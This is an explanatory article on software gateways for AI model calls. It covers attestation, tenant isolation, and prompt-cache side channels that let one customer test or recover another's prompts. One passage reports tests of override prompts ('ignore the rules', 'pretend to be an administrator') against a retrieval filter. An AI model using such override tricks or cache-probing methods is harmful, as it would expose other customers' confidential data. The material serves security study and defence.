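# Software gateways that imitate trusted execution environments for AI model calls

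## What a hardware enclave guarantees and what a model gateway does

A model gateway is software that sits between many callers and one or more AI models. It receives each request, checks that the caller is allowed to make it, forwards it to a company that runs a suitable model, and returns the answer. Engineers also call it an LLM router or LLM proxy, after the large language models it serves. Customers send private material through a machine that none of them controls, so some gateway makers promise isolation, integrity and confidentiality. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a machine whose memory the hardware shields from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and administrators. It offers much the same properties. An enclave-style gateway tries to provide them with software alone, without hardware-rooted proof of what it runs. No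 standard defines such a gateway, and a maker's promises about one mean little unless the maker specifies which adversary they hold against.

### The properties of an enclave

The usual definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper by an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers. It defines a TEE as an environment that gives "a level of assurance" of three properties:

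- data confidentiality: unauthorised parties cannot view data while the TEE is using it;
- data integrity: unauthorised parties cannot add, remove or alter that data;
- code integrity: unauthorised parties cannot add, remove or alter the code that runs in the TEE.

The word "unauthorised" matters most here because it may cover other applications on the machine, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access. Conventional security depends on trusting most of them. Encryption already protects data on a disk or on a network, but a processor computes on unencrypted data, and on an ordinary server whoever controls the operating system can read that data from memory.

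The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes how the hardware protects a workload's data. The processor fetches encrypted data from main memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload. The workload computes on the decrypted data inside the enclave, and the processor encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. No software outside the enclave has the key, whatever its privileges. An enclave can be a single process, as with Intel's SGX, which leaves little code to review but usually forces developers to restructure their application. It can also be a whole virtual machine, as with AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX. Existing applications then run unchanged, but the enclave includes a complete guest operating system, so there is more code to review.

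A guarantee's trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. An enclave removes the host's operating system and hypervisor from that base. The processor, its firmware and the program inside the enclave remain part of it, and a bug in that program can still leak data.

Together, the three properties also provide what Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call computational integrity, meaning that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. An enclave can't guarantee availability, because whoever controls the host can always switch it off. Protection against physical attacks is less clear. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the memory bus, as part of the problem to solve, but ANSSI notes that hardware vendors exclude physical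 attacks from their security targets. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves.

The three-property definition of a TEE does not mention hardware. That requirement comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, which defines confidential computing as computation in a hardware-based, attested TEE. The Consortium excludes TEEs with only software roots of trust because any layer of a computer is only as secure as the layers beneath it, so protection has to start as low as possible. In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) find the line between hardware and software TEEs too vague, since nobody has formally defined either category and firmware could belong to both. They propose a wider test, under which a hardware-based TEE is one that relies on help from the hardware to provide the three properties. Designs that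 are mostly software can pass this test. An enclave-style gateway still fails it, and is not a TEE even if its seller calls it one, because nothing in the hardware keeps the gateway's own operator out of its memory.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Isolation alone doesn't help a remote customer, who cannot tell over a network whether a server is really an enclave. Remote attestation gives the customer a signed statement, which they can check, that software with a given measurement is running in a genuine enclave. The measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software the host loaded into the enclave, so it changes if even one bit of that software changes.

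The Internet Engineering Task Force has a common vocabulary for the parties. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call the machine under examination the attester, the party that appraises its evidence the verifier, and the party that acts on the verdict the relying party. One of their examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine not known to be in a good state. A client that does its own checking is both verifier and relying party, and for such a client the exchange runs as follows:

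1. The host, which the client does not trust, loads the program into the enclave's memory.
2. The hardware hashes what the host loaded. The result is the measurement, $m$.
3. The client sends a fresh, unpredictable number $n$, known as a nonce or challenge.
4. The enclave creates a key pair for an encrypted channel and passes the public half, $pk$, to the hardware along with $n$. The hardware signs all three values with a key $sk$ that the host cannot reach, which gives the statement $\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m, n, pk)$.
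5. The client checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the processor vendor's public key. It confirms that $n$ is the number it sent, that $m$ is on its list of acceptable measurements, and that the processor's firmware is up to date.
6. Only now does the client set up the channel with $pk$ and send its data.

Each of the signed values blocks a different attack. Without $m$, the client would accept a genuine enclave running a program that copies everything to the host. Without $n$, the host could record one valid statement and replay it after changing the software. Without $pk$, the host could show the client a valid statement from a real enclave but handle the client's connection itself.

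Designs differ on the order. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's outline, the two sides first open a secure channel, then send the challenge through it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) puts the channel key inside the signed evidence, as in step 4, along with another key for signing records later. Including the channel key shows the client that its connection ends inside the enclave and not on the host beside it. Engineers call this arrangement remote-attestation TLS when the channel is an ordinary encrypted web connection.

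All of this depends on an assumption the client cannot check. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines that assumption as a game. An attacker may request as many genuine statements as it likes, and it wins if it produces one that passes verification although no enclave issued it. The scheme is sound if the attacker's chance of winning is negligible. Whether a particular chip meets that standard depends on its signing key staying secret and its vendor being honest. The root of trust is the key or component that a verifier has to trust because nothing beneath it can be checked. Birkholz and colleagues describe it as a component that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about it exists, and for a hardware enclave the manufacturer does this.

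Even a perfect attestation only identifies the code and doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. A measurement is useful to the client only if people have read the source code and can rebuild it to exactly the same hash (a reproducible build). A matching nonce shows that the signature came after the challenge, but the machine's state may change a moment later.

### What a gateway is for, and why it reads everything

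Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues built a model gateway at the payments company PayPal. Their paper, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), gives four reasons why letting each application call each model company directly breaks down as an organisation grows. Long-lived access keys spread through the applications, and nobody can trace or revoke them from one place. Software written for one vendor's request format cannot switch to another vendor without code changes. Nobody can set a budget across the organisation. Each team logs, limits and protects its traffic in its own way. PayPal's gateway now serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, across more than 100 models.

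Commercial and open-source products do similar work for anyone who signs up or installs them. Wang and Tian mention OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey. For each request, such a gateway authenticates the caller by a credential it issued. It then picks one of its accounts with a provider (the company that runs the model), attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, streams back the answer, and records how many tokens to bill. If the provider fails, the gateway may try another.

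Much of this requires the gateway to read the request. In PayPal's system, the name of the requested model is in the body of the request, so the gateway has to hold the whole body before it can choose a route. Translating from one vendor's format to another means rewriting the body, and a data-loss prevention filter has to search it for personal or payment details.

A model gateway sits between two connections encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic between two endpoints. It terminates the caller's TLS session, meaning that it decrypts the traffic and holds the plain text, and opens a separate session to the provider. An eavesdropper on either connection sees only ciphertext, but the gateway can read the entire exchange: the prompt, the answer, the inputs and outputs of any tools the model uses, and any passwords in the traffic. Xie and colleagues stress that such a proxy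 is meant to work this way. They also point out that the caller cannot tell from outside whether it received the provider's exact answer or a substitute. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found that some routers already exploit this.

Messaging services solved the same problem differently, with end-to-end encryption. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) explains that a messaging platform also stands between sender and recipient. The platform cannot read the messages it carries because the sender's device encrypts them so that only the recipient's device can decrypt them. A gateway cannot simply copy this, because it could not translate or filter a prompt encrypted for the provider alone. The provider would also have to offer a key for this purpose and decrypt the prompts.

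### A clinic, a law firm and six adversaries

Suppose a clinic and a law firm subscribe to the same gateway. The clinic sends consultation notes and gets back draft referral letters. The law firm sends contracts from an unannounced merger and gets back lists of risky clauses. The two are tenants, meaning separate customers of one shared system. The gateway company is the operator. It administers the software and the servers, which it rents from a cloud provider, and forwards both tenants' requests to an outside model. For the clinic, confidentiality means that others don't see a patient's diagnosis, integrity means that the dose in the letter is the dose the model wrote, and isolation means that no part of the letter reaches the law firm.

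Six adversaries could spoil this for the clinic:

- A network attacker watches or tampers with the lines between clinic, gateway and provider. TLS hides the content from this attacker but leaves the size and timing of packets visible.
- Another tenant, which could be the law firm or a thief with the law firm's password, sends requests of its own and looks for traces of the clinic's, for example in how quickly a shared cache responds.
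- An outside intruder has no legitimate role at all and gets into the gateway through a software flaw, a stolen administrator's password or a poisoned software package. From then on the intruder can do whatever the compromised part can do.
- The operator can read the gateway's memory, replace its code and edit its logs. One dishonest employee with the right access is enough.
- A cloud administrator controls the physical machine and the hypervisor under the gateway, and can copy the gateway's memory without the operator noticing.
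- The provider receives the prompt at the far end. It can keep the prompt, answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertised, or overstate the bill.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of AI models as a service, puts providers and intermediaries into a single class with a full view of prompts and outputs. Separating them is useful when analysing a gateway, because an enclave around the gateway could hide the prompt from the operator and the cloud administrator, but the gateway would still send it to the provider. Xie and colleagues make this separation by treating the operator as the adversary and assuming an honest provider. ANSSI also lists the chip's manufacturer and its suppliers as possible attackers, and they become a special concern for the clinic once its protection depends on a key inside the chip.

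The roles can overlap. An operator that owns its servers is its own cloud administrator, and a provider may run a gateway itself. The provider is the hardest of the six for a customer to defend against alone. Among the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, some cryptographic and hardware mechanisms protect against the provider, but a customer can adopt these only with the provider's cooperation.

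### The software substitutes

PayPal built its gateway to govern access and spending, not to imitate an enclave, but it is a good example of the protections a gateway can offer without special hardware. Its access and data-protection checks "fail closed", which means the gateway refuses any request it cannot check. Its credentials are "brokered", which means the gateway fetches the provider's key and attaches it to requests, so callers never see it. The code that translates between formats runs as a WebAssembly filter, a small sandboxed program that can reach only the resources its host grants it. The table pairs these parts, and a few that other gateways use, with the enclave property each one stands in for. The signed receipt in the last row is a record that uses hashes to bind a request to its response and is signed by the gateway or the provider.

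| Property | How an enclave provides it | What a gateway uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Data confidentiality | The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the key from the host | TLS on both lines; data-loss prevention that blocks, removes or disguises sensitive details before the provider receives them; metrics that do not store content |
| Data integrity | The hardware stops outside software from altering data in use | TLS on both lines; tests that the translation between formats preserves the content |
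| Code integrity | The hardware stops outside software from altering the running code, and the measurement exposes a different program | Versioned policies; a configuration check that stops the gateway from starting if it fails |
| Isolation from other workloads | Each enclave has its own protected memory and, in virtual-machine designs, its own encryption key | Separate credentials and policies for each tenant; sandboxed filters |
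| Controlled release of secrets | The client or a key server releases secrets only after attestation succeeds | Brokered credentials; access checks that fail closed |
| Evidence for an outsider | Remote attestation under a key in the hardware | Usage records and logs that the operator keeps; in some designs, signed receipts |

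## How a gateway keeps its customers apart

A gateway that serves both the clinic and the law firm must track which customer each request belongs to at every step. It checks the request against that customer's permissions, stores the records under that customer's name, and sends the prompt to a model that other customers are using at the same time. Ordinary access control handles most of this well. Isolation is weakest on the model server, where customers share memory that the gateway does not control.

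### One request through PayPal's gateway

The tenants of PayPal's gateway are the company's own developers, applications and business units. They have less reason to distrust each other than a clinic and a law firm do, but each has its own permissions, budget and data rules. Sasidharan and colleagues built the gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and divided the work between two programs. A control service outside the proxy makes the decisions that depend on other systems, such as who the caller is and how much they have spent. The WebAssembly filter inside the proxy handles text as it streams past. A text request goes through six stages:

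1. The caller presents an internal credential, and the control service resolves it to a person or a registered application.
2. The control service reads the model's name from the request, looks it up in a registry and checks whether this caller may use it. A forbidden model and a non-existent one produce the same "not found" response, so nobody can discover hidden models by trying names.
3. If the caller's use case requires it, data-loss prevention searches the prompt, using pattern rules and a detection model that PayPal hosts itself.
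4. The control service fetches the provider credential and checks rate limits and budgets.
5. The filter translates the request into the provider's format, and the proxy sends it.
6. As the answer streams back, the filter translates each piece and counts the tokens. The control service then works out the price and charges it to the caller's budget.

Data-loss prevention can block a prompt, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the answer. Substitutes are often more useful than masks, because a model can't apply an age limit when the date of birth has been masked. The detector makes mistakes, though, and Sasidharan and colleagues describe data-loss prevention as reducing exposure rather than preventing it.

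Checks on access and data fail closed, but a fault in the monitoring does not stop a request:

| Failure | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| The control service is down | The gateway rejects it |
| An access rule produces an error | The gateway denies it |
| A spending rule produces an error | The gateway denies it if the rule is in force, and only logs the error if the rule is on trial |
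| A data-loss check cannot finish | The gateway does not send it |
| The metrics service is down | It goes through |
| A policy update fails to load | It goes through the checks under the last working policy |

The compromise in the last row is that if an administrator withdraws a permission and the update fails to load, the permission stays in force until a later update succeeds.

These checks add little delay. In a benchmark against a simulated provider, two instances, each with four virtual processors, handled about 2,260 requests a second. The median added delay was 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests were delayed by no more than 11 milliseconds. Real delays may be longer, because all the simulated users shared one credential that the gateway had already checked and cached, and the measurement excluded the time spent processing responses. By September 2026, the gateway was handling millions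 of requests a day in production, with up to 60,000 a minute from a single workload, and PayPal put its availability at 99.999%.

### Labels, keys and walls

Every mechanism that separates customers in a gateway depends on particular software being correct. The simplest mechanism is to put the tenant's name on every record. PayPal's proxy logs each request, including rejected ones, with the user or application, the model, the tokens and the cost. It gives each request an identifier that callers can't choose, so a caller can't disguise a new request as a duplicate. When another internal platform calls on behalf of a user, it must present a token that names that user, and it can't substitute someone else's name. These records keep tenants apart only if the authentication service assigns the right name and every query on a shared database filters by it. A query that omits the filter can return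 the clinic's records to the law firm.

A separate encryption key for each tenant limits the damage from such a mistake. The usual technique is to encrypt each record with its own key and then encrypt, or wrap, that key. To save a conversation $x$ for tenant $t$, the gateway generates a random data key $k$, encrypts the conversation with it, and asks a key-management service to wrap $k$ under the tenant's master key $K_t$, which never leaves the service:

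$$c = \mathrm{Enc}_k(x), \qquad w = \mathrm{Wrap}_{K_t}(k)$$

The gateway stores $c$ and $w$ together and erases $k$ from its memory. To read the conversation later, it sends $w$ to the key service, which checks that the request is on behalf of tenant $t$ and returns $k$. A thief who copies the database gets only ciphertext. If a faulty query fetches the clinic's record while the gateway is serving the law firm, the key service should refuse to unwrap the key. Destroying $K_t$ makes every copy of the tenant's records unreadable, even in old backups. The key service, its access rules, and the gateway code that identifies the tenant to the key service all have to be correct.

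Per-tenant keys protect stored data, but the operator can still read prompts as they pass through the gateway. To include a stored conversation in a new request, the gateway has to unwrap the key and decrypt the text, because it must read the request to route and translate it, and an ordinary model server cannot compute on ciphertext.

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes keys that expire. Each key is derived by hashing a secret seed, a period of validity and a session identifier. The paper argues that once the period ends, a document becomes unreadable even if a public chatbot service has logged it. This doesn't follow, because the model can summarise a document only if the service receives the plain text, and a service that logs prompts will log that text. The formula also doesn't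 stop someone who still has the seed from computing the key later, so expiry depends on software deleting the seed on time.

The gateway must also divide its logs and caches by tenant. Some gateways store complete answers and return them when the same prompt comes again. If the gateway looks up an answer by a hash of the prompt alone, the law firm can receive a reply written for the clinic, so the hash must also include the tenant's identity. Logs leak when a debugging tool copies fragments of prompts into a stream that several tenants can read. Tenants have to trust the code that builds the cache's lookup keys and every program that writes to or reads from the logs.

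Finally, an operator can isolate each tenant's part of the gateway. Containers are the lightest option. Each tenant's processes see only their own files and network, but all of them use the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose every container at once. A sandbox puts another layer of software between the tenant's code and the kernel and allows only a restricted set of operations, so isolation depends on that layer being correct. A small virtual machine gives each tenant its own kernel, and isolation depends on the hypervisor and its virtual devices. Stronger isolation generally needs more memory and a longer startup time. The boundary must also lie between tenants. PayPal's WebAssembly sandbox confines the translation code, but the same filter handles everyone's requests, so the sandbox protects the proxy from a faulty translator without separating one tenant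 from another.

### One model for everybody

Isolating tenants at the gateway is much cheaper than giving each one a separate model, which needs its own graphics processors. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) argue that tenants can share a model safely if the software in front of it keeps their contexts separate. A context is all the text the model receives with a request. Unlike a simple gateway, their system, OGX, also searches document collections and runs tools for the model. Tenants' material gets mixed most easily during the document searches.

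A search engine ranks documents by how well they match a question, with no regard to who owns them. If the clinic and a hospital store their files in one collection, the hospital's question about a drug may bring up the clinic's notes simply because they match best. OGX deals with this in three layers. When a document enters the collection, the system labels it with its owner. When a user $u$ asks a question $q$, the system returns only the documents

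$$\{d \in D : \mathrm{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u,d) = \mathrm{permit}\}$$

where $D$ is the whole collection, $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable relevance and $P$ is the access policy. The third layer is the shared model, which receives only the documents that passed.

To test the filter, Arceo and Narsing set up three imaginary departments with 100 documents each and sent 300 questions from users in one department about another's material. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of these questions brought back at least one forbidden passage, and with it, none did. They also tried 90 prompts containing tricks, such as instructions to ignore the rules or pretend to be an administrator. Between 62% and 80% of these succeeded without the filter and none with it, because the filter checks only the user's permissions, not the prompt's wording. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to the search,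 most of it spent contacting the authentication server, while a reply from the commercial model took 3 to 7 seconds.

If the customer's program does the searching, a compromised program can skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the whole loop on the server, which added about 3 seconds per request and roughly halved throughput under heavy load. Some databases can only filter after the search has picked its best matches, and in a large collection those matches may all belong to other tenants. The filter then keeps the data secure but leaves the customer with no useful results. In one such database, the share of relevant passages among the top five results fell from 100% with 100 stored passages to 0.2% with 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this problem.

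The experiments support the first two layers more strongly than the third. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model server may leak any text it receives, so they filter documents before building the prompt. This works within a single request, because the law firm's prompt contains none of the clinic's documents for the model to repeat. But a shared server also receives the clinic's prompts, so sharing it is safe only if nothing those prompts leave behind can affect what the law firm observes. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing and cache leaks from their threat model, but most large model servers leave such traces.

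### What a shared prompt cache gives away

Before a model generates its first word, it processes the entire prompt and computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. (These keys are unrelated to encryption keys.) The numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts with the same opening have the same keys and values up to the point where they differ. Model servers store them in a key-value cache, also called a prompt cache, and reuse them for the shared opening when a later prompt starts the same way. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) found that on one data-centre graphics card, caching saved about 68 milliseconds for an opening of 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for one of 4,096.

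An attacker can use this to test guesses about other people's prompts. In the method *Mirage* (2026) describes, the attacker takes an opening $P$ that the victim is known to use, adds a guess $c_i$ at what comes next, appends some filler, and measures how long the first word of the answer takes. A quick answer means that somebody recently sent $P$ followed by $c_i$. If the clinic's letters all begin with the same long template and then give the diagnosis, anyone who has the template can try one diagnosis after another. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that an attacker can recover a prompt token by token by adding each confirmed guess to the opening. By Sun and Xiao's count, that attack took about 113 queries per token.

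This attack faces obstacles in practice. Servers store the cache in blocks, for example of 16 tokens, so the attacker may have to guess a whole block correctly. Commercial services often cache only prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens. Each guess also enters the cache, so the attacker learns nothing by testing it again. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) adds that the signal's strength varies with the length of the shared text, the model's size, the hardware and the server's load.

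Despite these obstacles, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used response times to find out which commercial services cached prompts and who shared the caches. According to Zhou and colleagues, the audit tested 17 providers in the second half of 2024 and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared their caches between users.

Providers then separated customers' caches more strictly. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 OpenAI kept a separate cache for each customer organisation and Anthropic kept one for each workspace within an organisation, though customers who reached Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud were separated only by organisation. This closes the leak between companies that buy directly from a provider, but a gateway's customers usually do not buy directly.

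### Gateways that merge their customers

Credential brokering, which hides provider keys from callers, can undo the provider's separation of customers. If a gateway sends the clinic's and the law firm's prompts under one account, the provider treats them as one customer with a shared cache.

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested this on OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, in November and December 2025. A simulated victim sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and an attacker with a different account then sent one with the same first 95%. Fahey found no cache sharing when both prompts went directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks, but all three showed some when the prompts went through OpenRouter's own provider accounts. Groq reported cached tokens for all of the attacker's requests, and OpenAI for 4.8% of them. Fireworks reported no such counts, but its response times showed sharing. The probability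 that chance alone would produce so large a difference in those times was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key, an option called "bring your own key". Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it and asked to see the code, then did not reply further.

Groq's response shows that an attacker may not need to measure response times. Many providers list the number of cached tokens in each reply because cached tokens cost less. Sun, Cai and colleagues built their test on this number. Alice sends a long random text $P$, Bob sends $P$ from another account, Alice sends it again, and Bob sends an unrelated text. If the four replies report $[0, h, h, 0]$ cached tokens for some $h > 0$, Bob has read from Alice's cache. If they report $[0, 0, h, 0]$, the cache works but keeps the two accounts separate. Alice's second request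 rules out the possibility that the provider never cached the text.

The test covered five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM and NewAPI. None tied customers to separate provider accounts by default. With two customers on one OpenAI account, every gateway produced $[0, 1408, 1408, 0]$, and the pattern was the same with Anthropic. Of 28 popular closed models examined on OpenRouter during a week in July and August 2026, 12 showed reads between accounts on at least one route, and these carried a third of the 28 models' combined traffic. One model tested negative. The other 15 were inconclusive or untested, so the true share could be higher.

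The evidence that an attacker can recover unknown text is much weaker than the evidence that one can confirm whether somebody sent a known text. In a controlled trial on one production route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words that a test victim had sent. They had only four candidate words to choose from at each position, and the experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 candidates per position, the same procedure would need 98,370. For most customers, a more realistic worry is that a rival could check whether a confidential template is in use, or whether somebody has recently submitted a particular contract. The reply doesn't show which customer sent the text, but in a gateway with few customers that may be easy to guess.

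AI agents make such checks easier because their prompts begin with long standard instructions. In 17 public examples, Sun and colleagues found between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that anyone could reproduce, enough to reach the minimum length for caching before the private part begins.

Gateways also have a commercial reason to encourage caching. PayPal's filter adds markers to prompts for Anthropic's models on Google's cloud that request one-hour caching, and in its best workloads up to 96% of the prompt text is already in the cache. The provider separates these caches only by organisation, so PayPal's developers presumably share one. Sharing may be a sensible trade-off within a single company, but a public gateway with the same design would let the law firm test for the clinic's prompts for an hour.

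### Separating the caches, and the price

Giving each customer a separate account with the provider is the most dependable remedy, but the number of accounts is limited. Sun and colleagues report that Anthropic allows an organisation 100 workspaces and that OpenAI does not let customers buy further organisations for themselves. A gateway with more than 100 customers therefore has to make some of them share an account.

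The alternative is to separate customers within one account. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, accepts a salt with each request, an extra value that it mixes into the cache's lookup keys. Two requests with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. The gateway must derive the salt itself, because a malicious customer could otherwise choose somebody else's. Sun and colleagues compute it as

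$$n_d = \mathrm{Trunc}_{128}\big(\mathrm{HMAC}_K(d, m, v, \varphi)\big)$$

where $d$ is the authenticated customer, $m$ the model, $v$ the provider and $\varphi$ the version of the policy. HMAC is a hash that only someone with the secret key $K$ can compute, and the gateway keeps its first 128 bits.

In a test of NewAPI with OpenAI as the provider, adding a value of this kind reduced reads between customers from three out of three trials to none, and customers could still reuse their own cached text. This separation isn't guaranteed, because OpenAI documents the field that carries the value as a hint for grouping requests, not as an access control. The value must also stay attached to the request through every retry, change of provider and further gateway. In a single build of another gateway, Sub2API, the code for one provider format kept customers apart while the code for another merged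 them.

Full separation is expensive because customers who use the same agent no longer share a cached copy of its standard instructions. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests and estimated that full separation would multiply costs by 2.3 to 3.1. Sharing only the public instructions and starting the separation at the first private token raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. This is safe only if the operator labels the public part correctly and the boundary lines up with the blocks in which the provider reports cached tokens. A block that straddles the boundary could reveal private text.

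Other defences use a program to select what to share. SafeKV shares only text that a detector classifies as harmless. Zhou and colleagues report that it stopped more than 94% of timing attacks on average and achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of a separate cache for each user. Its protection depends on the detector, because attackers can still test for any text the detector passes. *CacheSolidarity* allows the first reuse of another customer's text and then restricts later ones. Sun and Xiao, who also worked on *KeyPooling*, ran its code and found that a single test could detect the first reuse almost perfectly, and that the marks the defence leaves on restricted blocks revealed nearly as much.

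If customers share a cache, an attacker can still detect what is in it even when the gateway delays quick answers to look like slow ones. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao show why. Model servers work through a queue, so when cached text shortens one job, every job behind it finishes earlier too. An attacker can surround a test prompt with their own short requests and time those instead, so delaying the answer to the test prompt makes no difference.

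Sun and Xiao measured the attack's success as its advantage, the probability that it answers "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability that it does so when the text isn't. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the attack is always right. On one server with replayed real traffic at up to half its capacity, a single test reached at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays helped only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the time that caching saves. But even a very accurate test gives false alarms when the attacker has many wrong guesses to try. If one candidate in a thousand is cached, they can guarantee only that a "cached" answer is right at least 14% of the time.

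One of their trials bears directly on the case for sharing a model. A victim asked questions through a standard document-search system, and the attacker tried to work out which of four passages the system had put first in the prompt. The attacker was right in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on load, compared with 25% by chance. A filter like the one in OGX would not prevent this when both tenants are allowed to read the passages, as with a shared reference library, because the secret is which passage the victim needed. The filter would help with private documents, since an attacker who has never seen a text can hardly test for it.

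Sun and Xiao also prove that this limit is general. Anything a customer gains from other people's cached text, such as a faster answer, is evidence that the text was there. If each of the other accounts may leak at most $\varepsilon$, a customer's average gain from text that $k$ accounts wrote is at most proportional to $k\varepsilon$. With no leakage, only the provider can benefit. They recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, set by whichever layer can distinguish the groups, which for a gateway's customers is the gateway.

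Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, are more hopeful about very large services. They sent long and short prompts to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and checked whether other requests, sent at nearly the same time, slowed down. They found no effect beyond measurement noise, presumably because the traffic is spread over so many machines. In that setting, it may be enough to delay only the request that used the cache. The customer then waits as long as if nothing had been cached, but the provider can still use the capacity that caching frees. Their system does this, and on eight servers it kept up to 98.4% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, compared with 94.5% for a separate cache per account. They estimate the attacker's advantage at no more than 0.07, compared with as much as 0.98 without protection.

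Which result applies depends on where the model runs. An operator with a few model servers of its own has a setup like the one in the first experiment and should use salts. An operator that forwards calls to a large provider probably faces less risk from queues, but it can't install Isonomy on the provider's servers. It can ask customers to bring their own keys, spread customers across its accounts, or turn caching off where the provider allows it.

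### A separate model for every tenant

An organisation with enough money can avoid the shared cache. In Zhang and colleagues' design, each department has its own document store and its own copy of the model, which runs in a container, a virtual machine or a private cloud. The system erases conversations after use. They estimate that the hardware for each copy of a large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

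To test for leaks, Zhang and colleagues simulated a company with three departments (human resources, finance, and research and development). They gave each department's model only that department's confidential documents, then had users in one department ask for another's secrets, such as what employees in human resources earn. No secrets leaked. The paper doesn't say how many questions they asked, but the number would hardly matter, because a model can't disclose salary records it never received. The test in *Securing the Agent* was more informative because it repeated its own questions with the filter off, and they succeeded almost every time.

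The 92% success rate that Zhang and colleagues give for their defence is the average of the results of two different tests. Two of 35 attempts to break into the departments' databases with guessed or leaked passwords succeeded, so the defence worked 94% of the time. Two of 20 log entries visible to a tenant contained material that should not have been there, which gives a success rate of 90%. With so few trials, the real failure rates could be as high as about 19% for the databases and 32% for the logs, even if the tests were a fair sample of real attacks. They probably were not, because how often a guessed password works depends on which passwords the researchers chose, and a real company's may be better or worse.

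Another 72 tests examined whether the system erased conversations. The reported success rate of 76.75% is an average that gives equal weight to four very different kinds of failure. Files survived in 3 of 30 runs after the user's application crashed, and data remained in 4 of 30 runs after network or server faults. The system succeeded in 50% of the runs that tested screen capture and 80% of those that tested errors in the deletion timer. These last two kinds make up half of the average, although they cover only 12 of the 72 runs.

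These tests are more useful as a list of faults than as percentages. For example, the application sends its deletion request to the server only once, so if the connection drops at that moment, the conversation isn't deleted. A developer can fix this by making the application retry. A simulation can expose such faults in the parts it includes, but it can't measure how often real attackers would succeed. Because every department here had its own model, the tests also provide no evidence about tenants who share one.

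## What a gateway's operator or an intruder can read and change

The operator controls the labels, keys and sandboxes that separate the clinic's data from the law firm's. These can stop one customer from reading another's data, but the operator, or an intruder with the same access, can change or bypass them. Giving the clinic a private copy of the model doesn't prevent this, because the clinic's prompts still pass through the gateway.

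### The clinic's note inside the gateway

If a doctor sends a consultation note and asks for a referral letter, the gateway has to decrypt the note to handle it. When the gateway runs on an ordinary server, an administrator can copy its memory and search the copy for the patient's name.

The administrator can also use any key that the gateway can use. Whoever controls the gateway can have the key service unwrap the clinic's data keys at any time, because the service can't check whether a doctor requested the records. An intruder can use the gateway's provider credentials to run models at the operator's expense.

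The operator can change the rules just as easily. They can switch off data-loss prevention for the clinic, send its requests to a cheaper model, or add a few lines of code that copy every prompt to another server. They can also change the dose in the model's letter on its way back to the clinic.

The logs may not reveal any of this, because the gateway writes them. The operator can delete entries or stop the gateway from writing them. If the gateway immediately copies each entry to a system someone else runs, the operator can't change the entries already sent. But an intruder who takes control of the gateway can make it send false entries from then on.

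### What the usual assurances achieve

Operators often respond to these concerns with encryption at rest, customer-managed keys, a promise not to log, or an approval process for staff access. Each gives the clinic some protection, but none prevents a determined operator from accessing a prompt while the gateway is processing it.

Encryption at rest covers whatever the gateway writes to disk. It protects the clinic against theft of a disk or backup, but not against anyone who controls the running gateway.

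With customer-managed keys, the clinic keeps its master key in its own account at a key-management service and permits the gateway to use it. The clinic can then see when the gateway unwraps a data key, and thousands of requests in the middle of the night would suggest that somebody is copying its records. It can also withdraw permission, which stops the gateway from decrypting any more stored conversations. But the clinic can't recall data that the gateway has already decrypted, and the master key doesn't protect new prompts, because the gateway reads them before it stores anything.

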